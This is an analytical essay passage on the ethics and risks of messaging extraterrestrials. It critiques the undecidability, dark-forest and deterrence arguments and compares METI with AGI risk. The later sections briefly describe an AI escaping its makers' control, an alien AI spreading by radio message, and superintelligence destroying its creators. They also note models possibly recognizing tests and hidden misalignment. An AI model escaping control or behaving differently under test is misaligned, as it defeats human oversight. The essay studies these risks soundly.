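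The two sides disagree less about the physics than they seem to. Billingham and Benford wrote that we "have not announced ourselves", but they calculated that an antenna of about one square kilometre could detect television leakage from 50 light-years away, the same figure Haqq-Misra and colleagues gave. The two sides disagree about whether anyone would build a large enough antenna. Shostak had once suggested one the size of Chicago, and Billingham and Benford priced it at $60 trillion, close to a year of the world's economic output. They took Chicago's area to be 24,800 square kilometres, which is closer to the area of its metropolitan region. The city itself covers about 600 square kilometres, so an antenna that size would cost roughly $1.5 trillion at their price per square metre. That is still a lot for us, but perhaps not for a civilization that can cross interstellar space.

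They also played down radar, estimating a one-in-half-a-million chance that a narrow-band Arecibo beam is hitting a nearby star at any given moment. The chance of a hit adds up over decades for an observer who watches continuously. Zaitsev (2008) compared all radar transmissions with all messages and found that ETI were a million times less likely to detect the messages.

Shostak's argument has a gap, because a civilization able to detect Earth may not have looked. A gravitational lens magnifies only a tiny patch of sky, so its owners would need a reason to point it at us. A strong signal aimed at them could be that reason. Vakoch conceded to Mounk that a powerful message might reveal us for the first time to a civilization 1,000 light-years away, but said nobody wants to target stars so distant. However, a radio beam continues past its target, and a single tone from Evpatoria would remain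 detectable for thousands of light-years.

The philosopher Haramia (2024), in *Intentional astrobiological signaling and questions of causal impotence*, examined what critics call the Barn Door Argument. It holds that there is no point in stopping deliberate signals because we are already sending detectable ones, and that an activity is permissible if there is no point in stopping it. Haramia distinguished three things that "no point" could mean.

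It could mean that messages add too little to matter. Haramia answers that leakage fades quickly and radar is aimed at asteroids, while messages are aimed at planets that may be habitable, so a message may be more noticeable than anything else we emit. It could also mean that someone will detect us anyway, so holding back is like one member of a firing squad refusing to shoot. But nobody knows that anyone will detect our leakage, and a message might be the first or only signal they receive. Finally, it could mean that nobody can tell in advance what difference a message will make. Haramia accepts this but denies that it excuses the sender. Someone who posts a guess about a terrorist's identity online is reckless because they cannot know whether the post will vanish or ruin an innocent person.

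This refutes the claim that messages certainly make no difference, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that a particular message makes almost none, which is close to the truth for a message like Lone Signal's. Many ordinary activities carry a tiny chance of great harm, so we need at least a rough idea of how large that chance is before we call someone reckless.

Haramia considers a similar objection, that the argument would also forbid television, and replies that broadcasters do not intend to reach ETI and historically did not know that they might. A broadcaster who has read the paper does know, so only the difference in intention remains. Haramia adds that people who deliberately speak for humanity have a duty to represent it fairly. That is a good reason to consult widely about a message's content, but it does not affect whether the signal is dangerous.

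### The claim that the question is undecidable

Neither side could settle the sign of ⟨M⟩, which is whether contact would bring humanity net benefit or net harm. In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, Haqq-Misra (2018) tried to prove that nobody can. He claims that the question is undecidable in the same sense as the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

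The proof has four steps.

1. Assume that a machine T takes in all available information and settles the question. It starts in a state that means "unknown" and moves to "benefit" or "harm" if the information is sufficient.
2. Build a second machine, T′, that halts if and only if T reaches one of those two answers.
3. Whether T settles the question is now the same as whether T′ halts.
4. The halting problem is undecidable, so T cannot exist.

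The proof fails because the reduction runs in the wrong direction. To show that a problem is undecidable, one must show that a method for solving it would also solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra shows the reverse, that a method for solving the halting problem would also determine whether T answers. This is also true of easy problems. A program can be written to halt if a number is even and run forever if it is odd, so the same four steps would "prove" that no algorithm can tell even numbers from odd ones.

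A more basic problem is that a single yes-or-no question is always decidable in Turing's sense. If one program always prints "benefit" and another always prints "harm", one of them gives the right answer. We don't know which, but decidability requires only that a correct program exists. Undecidability arises only for infinite families of questions, such as the halting problem for all programs. Haqq-Misra's definition refers to "every question in the domain", and here the domain contains one question. One could create a family by asking what follows from every possible set of observations, but the proof would then have to show that those questions are as hard as the halting problem, and it contains no argument for this.

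Haqq-Misra also says that detecting extraterrestrial intelligence could resolve the question. New data would not help if the question were undecidable in Turing's sense, so it remains open because we lack evidence.

The informal point, which Haqq-Misra credits to a 2012 paper by Alan Penny, still holds. No amount of thought or ordinary astronomy is likely to tell us, before we detect anyone, whether contact would be good or bad. Even a detection might not, since a signal can reveal that its senders exist without revealing what they want. Haqq-Misra concludes that a moratorium therefore cannot be justified by a wish to learn more first, but this does not follow, because evidence can shift probabilities without settling a question. The 2013 paper had itself suggested that surveys of nearby planets might tell us more about where ETI are before we send powerful messages. And the moratorium Billingham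 and Benford proposed would end with an international consensus, which people can reach while still uncertain.

Haqq-Misra sets out three policies, each of which assumes something about ⟨M⟩:

- **Precautionary malevolence** assumes that ⟨M⟩ is negative. Nobody should send messages until SETI succeeds.
- **Assumed benevolence** assumes that ⟨M⟩ is zero or positive. Humanity should begin sending messages where the cost is reasonable.
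- **Preliminary neutrality** sets ⟨M⟩ at zero. Anyone willing to pay may send messages, and everyone stops for a worldwide discussion as soon as either SETI or METI succeeds.

Haqq-Misra proposes the third policy. "Malevolence" is an unfair name for the first, because ⟨M⟩ can be negative even if most ETI are kind, as in the earlier example with invented numbers. The third policy is also not neutral in practice, since it lets the senders go ahead. Haqq-Misra supports it by citing the lack of response to the few messages that could have succeeded by now. This is very weak evidence, because a reply from even the nearest of the 1999 Cosmic Call targets could not arrive before 2063.

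### What the 2026 declaration covers

The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, has had voluntary rules for SETI since 1989. Under Principle 8 of the original declaration, nobody should reply to a detected signal before "appropriate international consultations". According to Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017), a second protocol, on unprompted messages, would have required consultation before powerful transmissions, but the attempt failed over the same disagreement that divides people today. The Academy put a proposal to the United Nations in 2000, which the UN noted and filed. In 2010 the Academy's SETI committee shortened and updated the declaration but kept its core aims.

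Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, describe the next revision, which began in 2022. The clause on replies was among the hardest to settle. A draft in October 2024 made it stronger than in 2010, one in August 2025 offered softer wording, and one in September 2025 restored a plain instruction not to reply before consultation. In its press release, *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026), the International Academy of Astronautics says the update "involved more than 350" researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues report that they invited over 350 people to comment on the August draft and received 30 responses to the main form.

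The final text of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* is dated 1 June 2026. Principle 7 asks SETI practitioners to cooperate with consultations, held through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to answer a confirmed detection and what to say. It states, "Pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent." The declaration leaves the procedures for these consultations to a separate agreement.

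The principle covers only replies. According to a footnote, the declaration "does not address the separate and distinct subject" of messaging before a confirmed detection. *The Search for Technosignatures*, published in May 2026, likewise found no policy that guides or limits METI. Astronomers who have detected a signal should therefore wait for the United Nations before replying, but anyone may transmit before a detection. This distinction makes some sense, because a reply goes to someone we know exists, at a known position, and so is much more likely to reach them. But it leaves open the question Billingham and Benford raised in 2011 of who should decide before the first powerful message is sent.

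## The dark forest argument and the comparison with powerful AI

In *The Dark Forest* (2008), the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin gave a bleaker reason to keep quiet than anyone in the dispute over METI. In a passage that Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, quotes at length, Liu compares the universe to a dark forest where "every civilization is an armed hunter" who moves silently and shoots anyone he finds. This would also explain the Fermi paradox, because the surviving civilizations would be the ones that hide. The argument has four premises:

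1. Survival is every civilization's first need.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the universe's resources are finite, so they will eventually compete.
3. No civilization can verify another's intentions. Even if both are peaceful, each must wonder whether the other believes it, and a single exchange of messages may take centuries.
4. Technology can leap ahead quickly, so a neighbour that is harmless today may be dangerous by the time anyone can check.

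Liu concludes that a civilization should hide and should immediately destroy any other it finds. Even two peaceful civilizations could attack each other out of fear.

The first two premises are open to doubt. A universalist civilization might value something more than its own survival, and according to the Sustainability Solution, growth cannot continue indefinitely. But the argument can work even if these premises don't hold for every civilization. A peaceful civilization that cannot tell whether its neighbour is dangerous still has a reason to strike if doing so is safe and takes few resources.

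### When striking first pays

Suppose a civilization discovers a neighbour and counts its own destruction as a loss of 100 (the numbers here are invented). If it leaves the neighbour alone, there is a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour will one day destroy it, which is an expected loss of 10. A strike always works and uses resources worth only 1, so striking is better.

Now suppose the strike may leave survivors, or someone else may see where it came from. If the attacker is destroyed in return with probability *r*, the expected loss from striking is 1 + 100*r*. Striking has the lower expected loss only if *r* is below 9 per cent. At 20 per cent, the expected loss from striking is 21, more than twice the loss from leaving the neighbour alone.

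The games that Naudé uses to support the dark forest argument leave out the risk that an attacker gives away its position. In one of them, Earth broadcasts a signal and a civilization at Proxima Centauri can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike destroys Earth and makes the aliens somewhat safer, while a reply benefits neither side. Naudé concludes that the aliens should strike, but this follows directly from assuming that contact has no value and attacking has no downside. Naudé says that an attacker would worry about revealing itself, and including that worry in the payoffs could reverse the result.

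### The case for deterrence

Korhonen (2013) argues in *MAD with aliens?* that fear of retaliation is usually enough to prevent an attack. The title refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would attack because both would be destroyed. Korhonen accepts that aliens may be unable to verify each other's intentions and that any fast starship is a weapon. A one-tonne object at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as 131 gigatons of TNT, about 20 times the world's nuclear arsenal.

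American planners once faced a similar choice. In 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. Korhonen argues that the plan was rejected partly on moral and political grounds and partly because some Soviet warheads would almost certainly have reached their targets.

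An interstellar attacker would have even worse information. Korhonen calculates that if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, the average distance between them would be about 200 light-years. An attacker's information about its target would then be at least 400 years old when the weapon arrived, and the target might have built colonies in the meantime. Survivors could also repopulate a planet. Korhonen says that five thousand people, growing in number by 1 per cent a year, would become seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but that is still a short time for an attacker who wanted permanent safety.

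Other civilizations might witness the attack and decide that the attacker is a danger to them too. The most likely witnesses are colonies of the victim's or the attacker's species. A stronger civilization might even set up a weak-looking target as a decoy to draw out aggressors.

Korhonen combines these problems in a formula for the probability that an attacker suffers a counterattack:

P_punished = 1 − (P_identified × P_hit × P_destroyed × P_no third party)

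The four probabilities are that the attacker identifies every important target, hits them all hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no third party to fear. The chance of a counterattack is 18.5 per cent if each probability is 95 per cent, and 34 per cent if each is 90 per cent. Both are well above the 9 per cent limit in the invented example. To stay within that limit, an attacker would need to be nearly 98 per cent sure of each.

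These results depend on treating the four uncertainties as independent. If one good survey of the target would settle all of them, the chance of a counterattack could be closer to 5 per cent, and striking would again be worthwhile. The results also leave out the danger of waiting. If the attacker thinks its neighbour has a 50 per cent chance of destroying it, even a 34 per cent risk of retaliation is worth taking. Korhonen notes that the Cold War advocates of a first strike believed war was bound to come eventually. That follows only if the yearly risk of war never falls far enough, and better relations between rivals could lower it.

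Korhonen adds that a civilization too advanced to fear retaliation has no need to attack, because its victim can never threaten it. Liu's fourth premise challenges this directly, because a civilization that is safe from its neighbour today but might not be in a thousand years has a motive to strike now and little to fear from doing so. Korhonen's best reply is that the weapon takes time to arrive, and the attacker cannot know how far the victim will have advanced by then.

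Earth's survival is also some evidence against nearby hunters who shoot at any sign of life, though we would not be here to observe the alternative. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, point out that oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has been a visible sign of life for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has attacked. The evidence is weaker against hunters who wait for signs of technology, because they have had only about a century to notice us.

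### Neighbours nobody has seen

Most game theory about the dark forest assumes that everyone knows who the players are. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of the problem and found that ten make this assumption throughout. Dam's model drops the assumption and considers a civilization that wants to survive as long as possible, has located a neighbour, and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Time passes in steps, no attack is certain to succeed, and no information travels faster than light. Undetected civilizations may attack the first civilization, help it or strike its neighbour, and may do so in response to its choice.

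Suppose that one course is better than another if no undetected civilization acts. Let *m* be the number of extra steps of survival it is expected to bring, *a* the chance of surviving a step without an attack, and *n* the number of steps after the first. Dam proves that this course remains better, whatever else the civilization believes, only if the probability that an undetected civilization acts is at most

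*w* = *m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

In Dam's example, a neighbour is certain to attack in every step after the first. With *a* at 0.9 and two later steps, a civilization that strikes can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the three steps, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. So *m* is about 0.72 and *w* is about 0.445. Even against a known aggressor, the case for striking fails under some beliefs that give an even chance of an undetected civilization acting.

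The threshold is always below one half because undetected civilizations might punish one choice and reward another. Korhonen's witnesses only make striking more dangerous, but Dam shows they could also make it safer. A strike might reveal the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks first. A stronger enemy, now less sure that its target will still be there, then uses its only attack elsewhere. In Dam's example, the civilization is alive at the start of an average of 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it does neither.

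The threshold describes a worst case. Above it, some possible belief favours a different choice, but a civilization with a good estimate of who else is nearby may still have reason to strike. Over 200 later steps, the threshold in the aggressor example falls to 0.039, mainly because the model allows undetected allies to make a civilization almost certain to survive. If nobody helps, the threshold rises to 0.474. Dam's result therefore means that facts about the neighbour alone can't prove that we should always strike first or that we should always hold back, and Dam recommends neither.

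In Baum and colleagues' greenhouse-gas scenario, the aliens strike pre-emptively to protect other civilizations and would prefer humanity to change its ways, which gives humanity a reason to grow more carefully. Liu's hunters, by contrast, strike to protect themselves. Good behaviour would not reassure them, so the danger they pose is a reason to avoid being noticed at all.

Baum and colleagues also treat attack as one scenario among many, and they mention that communication delays might make interstellar war too difficult to coordinate. In Liu's argument, attack is the rule. His argument holds as a warning to humanity if even one civilization within range is able and willing to strike. But it explains the Fermi paradox only if practically every civilization hides or is destroyed, which is much harder to believe because the case for striking is so sensitive to the numbers.

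### Alien AI

One accident in the 2011 paper is an AI escaping the control of its benevolent alien makers, whose ethics would then no longer protect anyone. Baum and colleagues expect that the AI would probably destroy humanity while pursuing whatever objective it had. They think this objective would be extremely unlikely to benefit humans, since even people who tried hard to write a suitable one might fail.

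Turchin and Denkenberger give AI a much larger role. They assume that any civilization that does not destroy itself will build superhuman AI, so any ETI we encounter will most likely be one. They classify the risks by whether ETI do not exist, exist but have not reached us, or are already here. An alien AI might approach as a wave of self-replicating probes at nearly the speed of light, or lie dormant in the solar system. It might also arrive by radio, in a message containing lessons in a language, a promise of advanced technology, and plans for a computer and a program to run on it. The program would be an AI, which could then use Earth to send out more copies of the message.

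For this reason Turchin and Denkenberger think listening is more dangerous than sending. They estimate that SETI exposes humanity to perhaps ten billion times as many stars as METI does, because a message could reach us from a billion light-years away. But that number doesn't measure how likely anyone is to send a dangerous message. The attack also requires someone to build the computer and run the program, which they expect would happen if enough people could download it.

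Naudé also argues that any advanced ETI would probably be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds humans at intellectual tasks in most domains. If AI on Earth improves itself and spreads through the galaxy, and Earth is not special, the same should have happened on older planets. The conditional argument is reasonable, but it uses a forecast about one planet as evidence about all the others.

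Naudé suggests that AI could explain the Fermi paradox, because every civilization may eventually build a superintelligence that destroys it. Turchin and Denkenberger answer that this would not leave space empty, because the AI could spread through it after destroying its makers. Their objection is strong unless such AIs also destroy themselves or spread without visible effects.

Naudé concludes that humanity should develop AI faster to defend itself against alien AI. But Naudé also cites an estimate that we will meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years, so taking another century to make AI safe would use a tiny fraction of the time available. The danger of building an unsafe AI is much closer. Naudé concedes, too, that the fear of alien AI may be anthropomorphic, since superintelligences might prefer to cooperate or to avoid one another.

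### METI as a precedent for AGI

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) directly compares METI with AGI. Both pose the dilemma of whether to take a risk that would greatly improve human life if it succeeded but could end civilization if it failed. Baum treats METI and the first nuclear test in 1945 as precedents for AGI. Before the test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Baum considers the METI dilemma unresolved because nobody knows whether METI is safe, but thinks a catastrophe is much more likely with AGI.

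Baum imagines an AGI with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 50 per cent chance of doubling the population without making anyone's life worse. The expected population is the same with or without it. If the chance of success rises to 51 per cent, the expected population is 2 per cent higher. Baum asks whether humanity should then launch it. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the loss of the people now alive would refuse, because the size of the worst harm dominates the calculation, as it does in the formula for messaging.

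Baum then supposes that humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else if it does not build the AGI. Building it, with a 50 per cent risk, then looks like the better choice. This reasoning resembles Vakoch's argument that a civilization in trouble has less to lose from contact. Baum infers that improving human life in other ways would make a dangerous AGI less tempting. But the example omits the option of waiting. If the other dangers are spread over centuries, a few decades of research might make the AGI much safer while adding little to the risk from those dangers.

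The reasoning about power is also similar for ETI and AGI. Baum and colleagues expect contact to go the way ETI wants because ETI would be stronger, and Baum describes the same view of AGI, that the most intelligent party tends to gain the most power. Naudé explicitly connects the two, describing the danger of AI in terms of its capabilities and values and adding that we have no obvious way to align an alien AI's interests with ours.

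Aliens and powerful AI could both harm humanity without malice. Baum's example is an AGI whose only goal is to play better chess, and which kills everyone while turning the planet into a computer. The 2011 paper uses an example from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which aliens demolish Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass. The two examples closely resemble each other, though Baum does not link them. The 2011 paper does connect the two subjects through its escaped AI, which is both an alien danger and an AI one.

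A small group can also take either risk on everyone's behalf. About twenty people helped send the Cosmic Call message, and Baum warned that people could develop AGI on any sufficiently powerful computer. Baum did not draw this parallel himself.

The differences are just as important. People build AI and can influence its values through training, whereas an ETI's values would have formed without us. AI also becomes more capable in stages, so people can study weaker systems before they build stronger ones. They can run the same model many times under controlled conditions and change the next one if they dislike the results. With METI, we would wait more than eight years for a reply even if someone in the nearest star system answered at once, and we would learn very little from silence.

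AI developers can gather kinds of evidence about their models that nobody has about ETI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims or tendencies that appear across many situations) that nobody has noticed. It bases this on the company's experience with earlier models, its work with adversarially designed training and its tests of the models themselves.

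The evidence is still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

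METR had access to much more of Anthropic's data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that reassurance will fade as they improve. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Evidence from today's models may therefore be a poor guide to much stronger ones, and in this respect AI most resembles the problem of ETI. Developers can still slow down while they collect better evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in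 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The choice Baum described in 2014 is therefore now partly about pace.
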